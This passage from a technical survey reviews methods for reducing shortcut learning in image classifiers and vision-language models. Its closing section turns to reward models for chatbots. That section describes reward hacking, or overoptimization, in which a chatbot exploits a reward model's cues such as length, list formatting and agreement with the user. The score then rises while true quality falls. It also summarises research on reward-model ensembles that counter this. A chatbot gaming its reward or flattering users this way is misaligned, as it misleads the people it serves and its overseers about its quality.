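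DFR and group DRO kept most of their published gains, but Just Train Twice's gain on CelebA fell from 34 points to 5. Always keeping the last epoch probably hurt Just Train Twice, because it depends on careful tuning. DFR is also sensitive to implementation details. *SAGE* reports a worst-group accuracy of only 62.8% from a single DFR refit on real CelebA validation images, without the L1 penalty or averaging.

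### What the gains cost

In a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, mean accuracy on CelebA fell by 2.4 points with group DRO, 4.0 with DFR and 7.3 with Just Train Twice. For each point of mean accuracy lost, worst-group accuracy rose by 17.5, 10.4 and 4.7 points respectively. The drop in mean accuracy also varied by dataset. With DFR, it was 0.7 points on MultiNLI and 4.9 on CivilComments.

Blond men are so rare in CelebA that even a favorable ratio can mean many more errors overall. Among 10,000 images in the same proportions as the training set, about 85 show blond men. DFR gets about 35 more of these right than ERM, but makes about 400 more mistakes overall. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much errors on the small group matter and whether that group will stay small.

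On Waterbirds, the drop in mean accuracy depends on how researchers calculate the mean. Kirichenko and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, so their mean estimates accuracy when 95% of birds appear on their usual background, as in training. By that measure, DFR loses 3.9 points. The 90.8% for ERM in the last row of the main table is probably a plain average over the test images, half of which have a misleading background. SAGE's mean is higher, at 93.5%, so a robust model can also be more accurate on average when the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

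The loss in accuracy can be much larger when the core feature is hard to recognize. Alavi trained networks from random weights to tell cats from dogs in small images with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a color tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. ERM reached 99.2% accuracy on new images with the same shortcuts, but accuracy based on the animals alone was only about 73%.

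*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports another drawback. Among the models trained for the paper, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of images given a label that belong to that class. Suppose 13% of images show blond people, as in the CelebA test set. A classifier that finds 80% of them and mislabels 2% of the others has a precision of 86% for "blond". One that finds 92% and mislabels 9% has a precision of 60%. These rates are invented, but they give mean accuracies close to those of ERM and DFR. In medical diagnosis, a drop like this would mean many more false alarms.

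### Twelve datasets and four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. They tried 16 random settings for each algorithm and reran the best setting with three seeds. In their main comparison, no group labels were available for training or tuning. Methods that need groups treated each class as a group, and the researchers chose settings by accuracy on the worst class.

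Averaged over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for Just Train Twice and 52.9% for Learning from Failure. Group DRO, now minimizing the loss on the worst class, reached 64.5%. DFR reached 66.2%, and CRT, which also refits the last layer on class-balanced data, reached 66.1%. DFR reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, but that dataset's validation set already has balanced backgrounds within each class. On CelebA, DFR reached 73.7%, far below the 88.3% it gets with group labels.

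The researchers also tested whether balancing the data helps more when training the feature extractor or when training the last layer. They grouped the datasets by the main way the test data differed from the training data.

| Main difference | Change from balancing for the extractor (points) | Change from balancing for the last layer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut predicts the label only in training | −0.3 | +8.1 |
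| Some classes are rare in training | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Some attributes are rare in training | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Some attributes appear only in testing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For shortcuts, this agrees with the finding that ERM often learns the right features and weights them badly. But a better last layer doesn't help with rare or entirely new attributes. A scanner that is missing from the training data is an example of a new attribute, and no balancing scheme in the study improved on ERM for new attributes.

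The study also offers a partial remedy for tuning without group labels, which is to stop training when worst-class accuracy peaks. On six datasets, this left worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below the best stopping point chosen in hindsight, compared with 15.0 points when stopping at the highest overall accuracy. Worst-class accuracy needs only ordinary class labels, so there is little reason not to use it. Even with this criterion, though, Just Train Twice scored 48.3% on CelebA, below ERM's 57.6%.

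### Benchmarks that disagree

A method that ranks first on one benchmark may do badly on another. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared the scores that Yang and colleagues had published for different datasets. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++, a larger collection of photographs in varied surroundings, were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++. Its NICO++ ranking is also unstable, since it has the highest score on that dataset in Yang and colleagues' comparison without group labels.

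Bell and colleagues propose three tests for a benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose similar problems should rank the methods similarly. To measure similarity, they train one network with ERM and another with group reweighting, then calculate

K = log [P(correct labels of the worst test group | reweighted network) / P(the same labels | ERM network)]

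A high K means the shortcut accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift and −0.47 for NICO++. Shortcuts therefore don't seem to be the main difficulty in NICO++, which helps explain why its results disagree with those on Waterbirds.

ImageNetBG, a benchmark for reliance on image backgrounds, failed all three tests. MultiNLI failed the third, which matters because group DRO's overall lead in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues came entirely from MultiNLI. The MultiNLI result is less certain, however, because K depends on the network. Bell and colleagues warn against comparing K between image and text networks, and they had only one other text benchmark.

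Bell and colleagues suggest that engineers calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This requires group labels. They tested the rule on eight datasets against group DRO, the best method on average over all benchmarks. The rule did at least as well on six of them, but most of the gains were under 2.5 points, and on MetaShift it did 3.6 points worse. Averaging their results over the eight datasets gives 71.8% for the rule, 71.5% for always using group DRO and 72.3% for always resampling the groups equally. Resampling is therefore at least as good a default as either, and it was among the four methods they found both accurate and consistent across benchmarks.

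### Eight examples per minority group

The standard benchmarks have dozens or hundreds of minority examples for tuning. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods with far fewer. They built eight small datasets from synthetic squares, CelebA faces and Camelyon17 tissue images. Each dataset had 800 training and 200 validation images, including eight training and two validation images per minority group. A ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was less extreme. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with ERM on each dataset, then tried to correct each trained network with five methods.

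Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate the direction in the network's features that represents the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to it. A third, CFKD, generates altered images that change the network's prediction. A teacher checks whether the true class has changed as well. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the image to the training set with its original label.

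Averaging the published results over the nine datasets gives:

| Method | Mean of the group accuracies (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

The ranking is not a fair test of DFR or group DRO. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender refit DFR on training images that the network had already seen, usually 32 of them. The network already classified most of these sets perfectly, which left DFR almost nothing to correct. DFR raised the mean of the group accuracies from 72.5% to 82.7% on the follicles, where the refitting set had 372 images and the network still misclassified some of them. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to the finished ERM network instead of training with it from the start.

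CFKD had an advantage because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data without the shortcut. In practice, the teacher would be a human expert, but either one supplies information that the other methods lack. Bender also helped develop CFKD.

More generally, the study found that model selection became unreliable. With two validation images per minority group, accuracy on the group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right on half of new images from the group has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, so about five of 20 such networks would appear perfect. On one CelebA dataset, validation accuracy was highest with P-ClArC applied at the first layer, but test accuracy was highest with it at the sixth. The follicle dataset had more validation images, but the selected P-ClArC model still scored only 76.6%, when another would have scored 81.1%.

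Estimating group labels caused further problems. The researchers clustered heatmaps of what drove the network's predictions and inspected the clusters by hand, but this gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. In another dataset, only 6 of the 30 images assigned to one minority group belonged there.

### Several shortcuts at once

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* found, on UrbanCars and variants of ImageNet, that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen a network's reliance on another. In Alavi's rerun on UrbanCars, Just Train Twice removed the accuracy loss caused by a misleading background, but the loss caused by a misleading object beside the car grew to 16.4 points.

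Alavi explains the effect with a linear model in which each cue contributes evidence independently. If a cue agrees with the label with probability p in training, its strength is s = ln(p/(1 − p)). The model classifies a group correctly when

s_core + (strengths of shortcuts that agree with the label) − (strengths of shortcuts that mislead) > 0

Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time, the background 95% and the object 90%. Their strengths are 2.2, 2.9 and 2.2. When only the background misleads, the total is 2.2 + 2.2 − 2.9 = 1.5, so the model is correct. If training removes the model's reliance on the object, the total falls to 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 and the model is wrong, because the object no longer offsets the misleading background. When both shortcuts mislead, removing that reliance raises the total from −2.9 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this theoretical model, removing a shortcut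 never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can harm particular groups.

Networks trained on photographs behaved similarly. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut, then trained on images with randomized backgrounds, watermarks or both.

| Shortcut randomized in training | Accuracy when only the background misleads (%) | Accuracy when only the watermark misleads (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
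|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |

Randomizing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The side effects were much larger on the cat-and-dog images. After Alavi added four more shortcuts and randomized only the original four, accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only the new shortcuts were misleading.

Group labels become less useful as shortcuts multiply, because few or no training images contradict all of them. In the original cat-and-dog set, the expected number of images in which all four shortcuts point to the wrong class is 8,000 × 0.05⁴ = 0.05. Worst-group accuracy on that set was 34.4% with Group DRO, 43.6% with DFR, and 70.9% when training randomized every shortcut. An engineer who labels and corrects one known shortcut should therefore also test for others. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations,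 and Confounders* (2024) warns that passing tests for known shortcuts doesn't establish that a model uses meaningful features.

### What the extra information buys

When the training set contains minority examples, group labels give the most reliable gains. Group DRO and DFR improved on ERM by more than 40 points on CelebA, whose validation set is about as skewed as its training set, so the gains did not require data from new conditions. Without any group labels, SAGE and the method of Garg and colleagues still reached about 86% on CelebA and 88% to 90% on Waterbirds. Both datasets are favorable cases with one dominant shortcut. Across the 12 datasets of Yang and colleagues, the best method without group labels gained only about 6 points.

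If the shortcut predicts every training label, group labels add nothing. In that case, DivDis needs unlabeled target images and a few target labels. Gradient penalties can work without the target images, but someone still has to choose among the trained models.

Edits that change only the shortcut can replace both group labels and target images. Alavi's method, PEEL, tests which edits change a network's output most, rejects types of edit that alter the true class, and trains on the rest. With exact background and object swaps, its worst-group accuracy was 94.0% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars. A version that proposed its own edits and made them with an image generator reached only 80.0% and 72.0%, largely because most of its accepted edits didn't change the background. Edits that change the class by mistake do more harm. On the watermarked Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy from training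 with randomized backgrounds fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits swapped in the wrong kind of bird and kept the old label.

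## Does large-scale pretraining remove the need for these methods?

Networks trained on Waterbirds learn to use the background as a shortcut because the dataset has very few training images of waterbirds on land. Hundreds of millions of web images presumably include far more, such as ducks on lawns and gulls on rooftops. A network trained on those images should already have features for birds, and the background would have been a less reliable cue in its training data. Engineers can also use such a network zero-shot, without training on the biased dataset. If this is right, group labels and disagreement losses are workarounds for small datasets, and larger models will make them unnecessary.

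The evidence supports part of this argument. Large pretrained networks usually have the core features for everyday photographs. But their zero-shot predictions still depend on context, and fine-tuning them on a biased dataset can make them rely on its shortcut.

### Pretrained networks already have the features

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, varying the architecture and the pretraining, and refitted each network's last layer on group-balanced validation data. The best results came from ConvNeXt Large, a modern convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k (a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes). Its worst-group accuracy was 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Group DRO with the usual ResNet-50 reached 91.4% and 88.9%. Networks with higher ordinary test accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after the refit.

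Pretraining supplied most of the useful features for Waterbirds. One ConvNeXt reached 94.0% when the researchers fitted only its last layer, and 94.3% when they first trained the whole network on Waterbirds. Many of the same bird species are classes in ImageNet-22k, so the researchers warn against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning. On CelebA, the best network reached 88.3% without training on the dataset's faces. Pretrained features worked less well on satellite images, which look different from ImageNet photographs. The best accuracy on the worst geographic region was 50.6%, even after training on satellite images.

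All these scores depend on group labels for the refit. Without the refit, a ConvNeXt trained with ERM reached 88.9% on Waterbirds, close to group DRO. On CelebA, however, the best of the 78 networks, a ResNet-101, reached 51%. A much larger ConvNeXt had better average accuracy but a lower worst-group score. Pretraining had supplied the features needed to recognize blond men, but ERM weighted those features badly.

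### Zero-shot predictions still depend on the background

A zero-shot model avoids the biases of the task's training set but keeps those of its pretraining data. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's original CLIP on the Waterbirds dataset. CLIP had been trained on 400 million captioned images and never on Waterbirds, yet it recognized 88.3% of the waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land.

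In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang, Lin and colleagues looked for such effects in unedited photographs. They collected pictures of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and labeled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a small CLIP model on the pictures and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs on "easy" backgrounds and 5,926 on "hard" ones. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

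Over the whole dataset, that model's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%, but this drop is inflated because the researchers chose the photographs based on the model's mistakes. Other CLIP models give a fairer estimate, and most of them lost between 9 and 24 points. Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP models, but the choice of photographs biases that comparison against CLIP too. They point out that earlier tests had the opposite bias because their makers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers.

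The background may not explain the whole drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) removed the backgrounds from the photographs, and for two strong CLIP models, gaps of about 10 and 6 points remained between the easy and hard groups. The animals in the hard group may themselves be harder to recognize. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) used heatmaps to sort a CLIP model's errors by the part of the image that caused them, and attributed only about 6% of the errors in the easy group and 7% in the hard group to the background. About 60% were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

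The heatmap test could underestimate the effect, since a background can change which of two similar cats the model picks even if the model responds mostly to the cat. Agarwal and colleagues also changed the background directly, using an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with some classes losing almost nothing and others more than 50 points. Some of the loss may come from flaws in the edited images, but CounterAnimal and this test make it hard to argue that web-scale training removes the dependence on background.

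Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, traced this kind of failure to the pretraining data. They measured how much more often pairs of words appeared together than chance would predict in the captions of LAION-400M's 400 million web images. They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with a second thing. CLIP's accuracy on the object was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs that were most strongly associated than for the 5% that were least associated. Because the measure corrects for how common each word is, rare objects alone don't explain the gap.

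Collecting more data is an inefficient way to close this gap, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of concepts. Increasing model size barely narrowed the gap, which was 14.8 points for the smallest of four models trained on the same images and 13.4 for the largest.

### Model size, data size and curation

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models zero-shot. The models match images with text, as CLIP does, and have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The researchers measured average accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which has one shortcut, and UrbanCars, which has two.

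The first two rows of the table show rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The last row comes from 26 comparisons in which only network size changed.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
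| Average change from a larger network (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Larger networks were reliably better on ImageNet, but size made no consistent difference on UrbanCars. The average change there was a loss of 4.2 points, but individual results varied widely, with 12 comparisons showing a gain and 13 a loss. In one family of models, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% to 50.4% as the network grew. The correlation depends on how the captions are worded, and was 0.19 instead of 0.05 with a different set.

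Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models become better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.52 with model size when both the background and the nearby object matched the type of car, but only 0.16 when both were misleading. Its correlation with the amount of data stayed at about 0.5 or higher in every group.

This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that larger CLIP models lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal and that more training data did not reliably help. Three models trained on the same 2 billion images appear in both studies:

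| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | CelebA worst group (%) | UrbanCars worst group (%) | Accuracy lost on CounterAnimal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (smallest) | 75.2 | 83.3 | 72.8 | 16.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.9 | 84.4 | 48.8 | 12.6 |
| ViT-bigG/14 (largest) | 80.1 | 87.6 | 78.4 | 10.6 |

The measurements are therefore compatible, and they differ because the benchmarks differ. In CounterAnimal, a model chooses among 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a model that is better at ImageNet has an advantage on both the easy and hard photographs. In UrbanCars, a model chooses between two types of car, and there are two shortcuts. A claim that scale does or doesn't remove shortcuts needs to specify the benchmark.

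The quality of the training data may matter more than its size. On UrbanCars, models trained on a carefully filtered set called DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7%, while models trained on a similar amount of less filtered data averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap of about 25 points to curation alone. Their other results are less clear, as these pairs of datasets of similar size show:

| More curated set | CelebA (%) | UrbanCars (%) | Less curated set | CelebA (%) | UrbanCars (%) |
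|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | 78.0 | 78.7 | CommonCrawl-2.5B | 77.7 | 54.1 |
| DFN-2B | 73.3 | 62.8 | LAION-2B | 76.0 | 62.2 |
| DataComp-1B | 81.1 | 62.0 | CommonPool-1B | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 74.7 | 47.5 | LAION-400M | 79.0 | 60.3 |

Only the first pair shows a large gain on UrbanCars, and it shows none on CelebA. The averages also mix different network designs. Most of the models trained on DFNDR-2B seem to belong to one family, MobileCLIP2, so part of the 25 points could come from that family's design or training method. In seven sets of comparisons between more similar designs, curated and larger datasets still tended to do better. But "curated" covers many procedures, and a filter that selects images whose captions fit well need not balance backgrounds.

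One of the best zero-shot models, a SigLIP model, scored 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars without any training on either dataset, about as good as group DRO in the comparisons on those datasets. Ordinary accuracy would not have identified it, because another model with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (83.0% versus 83.1%) scored 31.2% on UrbanCars. Choosing between the two would require group-labeled test images.

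### Models that answer questions about images

Unlike CLIP, larger vision-language models such as GPT-4o combine an image encoder with a language model and can answer questions. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark of 124 shortcuts for these models. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, and a model that associates umbrellas with rain gets the weather wrong.

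The researchers began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o and human annotators narrowed these errors down to 194 that seemed to come from a spurious feature. For each of these 194 questions, they generated ten images with the feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 questions for which at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate when the feature was present.

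They tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier, all older than the best models of late 2026. The table shows five of them.

| Accuracy (%) | Original questions | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
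| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original questions. GPT-4o's score is weak evidence because the researchers selected questions it had answered wrongly. The low scores of other companies' models are better evidence that the same shortcuts cause errors in many models. The selection still exaggerates the problem because it leaves out every question on which the suspected shortcut did no harm. Each set also has only ten images, so a difference of 30 points is three images.

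Asking the models to reason step by step helped little. In a separate run, telling GPT-4o to identify possible spurious features and then ignore them raised its score from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is about chance level. Fine-tuning worked much better. Yang and colleagues trained Llama on the generated images for some of the shortcuts, and its accuracy on questions about shortcuts not used in training rose from 41.6% to 80.0%. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of that loss, though accuracy on the new shortcuts fell to 71.2%. A model trained only on cases in which the obvious cue misleads may learn to rely too little on obvious cues that are usually right.

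Newer open models still benefit from targeted correction. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained several models, including Qwen3.5-9B, to stop reporting objects that the background suggests but the image does not contain. The training reduced these errors and mostly preserved the models' general performance.

### Fine-tuning can bring the shortcut back

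Many users fine-tune a pretrained network on their own data, which may contain a shortcut that was weak or absent in pretraining. Even fitting a linear classifier on frozen features can make the model rely on that shortcut. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that CLIP became significantly less robust when researchers fitted a linear classifier for ImageNet on its frozen image encoder.

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) compared linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image features with zero-shot predictions from text. The text-based predictions were more robust to spurious visual features but did worse when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane". The paper also tested a linear classifier trained to detect melanoma from the features of a CLIP model for skin images. The classifier had learned to associate a red hue with "not melanoma", and making the images redder reduced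 its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. Randomly varying the features along the red-hue direction during training reduced this drop from about 21 points to 5.

Refitting the last layer can therefore add a shortcut or remove one, depending on whether the data for the refit are biased or balanced.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) offers a general rule for when pretraining still helps after fine-tuning. Pretraining helps a model handle inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data, such as night photographs when all the fine-tuning photographs show daytime. It does not correct biases within the fine-tuning data, such as a set in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors.

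They prove a version of this rule for logistic regression. Each gradient step changes the weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it can only move them in directions that those inputs cover. If the loss has a minimum, training ends at

final weights = part fixed by the training data + part of the starting weights in directions the data don't cover

Pretraining sets the starting weights, so it affects predictions only in those uncovered directions.

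Suppose an animal cue and a background cue are each +1 or −1 and always agree in training, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The only inputs are therefore (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A logistic classifier gives the correct probability of 90% when its two weights add up to about 2.2, but the data don't determine how to divide that sum between the cues. If the weights start at zero, training ends with 1.1 on each, and the cues cancel out when they conflict. If pretraining has set the starting weights to (2, 0), training ends at about (2.1, 0.1), and the prediction follows the animal cue when the two conflict. But if the training set includes images in which the cues conflict, those images determine both weights, regardless of where they started.

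By this reasoning, pretraining could help when the simple cue and the label are completely correlated, though it may not help enough. In Benoit and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds without its minority groups, pretraining improved a ResNet-50 trained with ERM, but the network still did worse than chance on its worst group.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on real networks by measuring effective robustness. Models trained from scratch tend to lie along a line when their accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on ordinary test data, and effective robustness is how far a model lies above that line. Fine-tuned pretrained networks lay well above it when the test images were upside down or had a tint absent from training. They had almost no effective robustness when the tint matched the label in the training images but not in the test images. A CLIP model fine-tuned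 on CelebA also had very little. A pretrained model can still have higher worst-group accuracy than a weaker model, because being more accurate overall moves it up along the line.

### When more data removes a shortcut

The theorem treats the input features as fixed, but pretraining can also make the core feature easier to learn. This may be why ConvNeXt did so well on Waterbirds without a refit. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give an account that covers both effects. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, in which a decision rule costs

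bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label

where N is the number of training examples. A label to which the rule gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an accurate rule needs fewer bits per label. The cost of describing the rule is paid only once, so a simple, less accurate rule is cheaper for small N and a complex, more accurate one is cheaper for large N. They cost the same when

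N = (extra bits to describe the complex rule) / (bits per label it saves)

Suppose the background is right for 95% of bird images and a rule based on the bird is right for 99%. With suitably confident predictions, the background rule needs 0.29 bits per label and the bird rule 0.08. If the bird rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the cheaper one at about 9,700 images, twice the size of Waterbirds. If pretraining has already supplied most of the description, so that only 500 extra bits remain, the switch comes at about 2,400 images. (The bit counts for the rules are invented.)

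More data of the same kind can remove a shortcut only if the shortcut sometimes fails in training. If it never fails, there are no errors to correct, so using the core feature saves no bits. Broader data help by making the shortcut less accurate. If the background predicted the label correctly for only 80% of the images, the core feature would save enough bits to offset its extra 2,000 after about 3,100 images. This suggests why a larger web crawl may leave a shortcut in place if objects still appear in the same settings.

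More data can also make a network less robust. Suppose the shape of a tumor predicts the diagnosis well, but subtle marks that identify the hospital add a little more information. The marks are too hard to learn from a few images, but with enough images their benefit outweighs the added complexity, and the network starts using a cue that fails at new hospitals. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of data can protect the network in such cases. Pretraining might remove some of that protection if it makes the marks easier to learn.

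The researchers tested both situations on a version of Colored MNIST with small watermarks as the complex, unreliable cue. They estimated the complexity of each rule from how much data a network needed to learn it, then predicted the dataset size at which networks would switch cues. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. However, real networks switched gradually, while the theory assumes that each rule uses a single kind of feature. The networks also started from random weights, so the experiment did not test the suggested effect of pretraining.

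### Combining pretraining with the other methods

If pretraining and bias correction fix different errors, using both should work better than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, where the test set came from later years and models did worse in some regions of the world. Effective robustness improved both when they started from CLIP and when they refit the last layer on group-balanced data, and it improved most when they did both. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and the combined model got most of both sets right.

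Pretraining can also reduce the amount of unbiased data needed. Researchers edited CelebA photographs of women, changing only the hair color, so that each blond woman had a counterpart with the same face and darker hair. Fine-tuning CLIP on just 64 of these images gave a more robust model than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA, although the small set contained no men. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images also became robust, but they needed many more images to reach similar accuracy. Editing photographs worked better than balancing the groups in unedited ones.

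## Do these methods work for language models and reward models?

A request to a chatbot rarely has a single correct answer that could serve as a training label. Engineers therefore often train chatbots with a **reward model**, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score. To build one, they collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which is better. They then fine-tune a pretrained language model to predict the choices, using

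P(people prefer response 2) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Scores of 2 and 1 give the better response a probability of 73%.

The chatbot is then trained with reinforcement learning to write responses that score highly, usually with a penalty (the KL penalty) for moving too far from its starting point. A simpler alternative is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

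### Several cues predict what people prefer

Features other than quality also predict these choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people tend to prefer longer responses and that reward models typically rely on several correlated spurious features. Agreement with the user is another such cue. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for it using questions on which a reward model already scores the right answer highest. It adds a wrong answer suggested by the user and checks whether the model still scores the right answer higher. The paper lists this bias as unsolved.

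Even a weak shortcut in a reward model can do harm, because training pushes the chatbot toward whatever responses raise its score. Unlike the fixed test images in Waterbirds, these responses can contain a far stronger version of the cue than any pair the reward model was trained on. The score then keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

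Length is also partly a valid cue, since some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two length corrections that weakened the link between length and score but lowered overall accuracy. They also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response. The paper argues that correcting a single bias pushes the chatbot toward others, much as removing one shortcut on UrbanCars made models rely more on another.

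Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models trained on the same preference data can differ. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The largest models agreed with human choices on held-out summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

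### Do ensembles of reward models help?

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should produce a reward that is harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one pretrained model five times with different seeds and compared three ways of combining the scores. The example here uses invented scores.

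| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Response B | 2.5 from every model | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

One model's high score is enough to make A win on the mean. The other two rules choose B.

To measure true quality cheaply, the researchers used a larger "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. This model also labeled the training pairs, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are only a rough guide because reward scores have no natural zero. Overoptimization did not occur with the two cautious rules, but it did occur with the mean when labels were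 noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using human preferences. They compared ensembles of five models that shared a pretraining run with ensembles of five from different runs. With best-of-n sampling on summaries, a larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat the original language model's output:

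| Reward model used to choose | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3 |
| Five models, same pretraining run | 87.3 |
| Five models, different pretraining runs | 90.0 |

Varying the reward models' pretraining therefore helped more than varying their fine-tuning, but some errors appeared in every model regardless of pretraining. Reinforcement learning with the mixed-pretraining ensemble doubled the length of the summaries, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected. About 8% of chatbot answers in the preference data were written as lists, compared with roughly 50% after reinforcement learning. When the goal was factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

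Differences in the design of the two studies may explain much of the disagreement. A simulated test can't detect a bias that the gold model shares with the ensemble. For example, if the gold model gives longer answers higher scores, a longer answer counts as an improvement.

### Errors that every member shares

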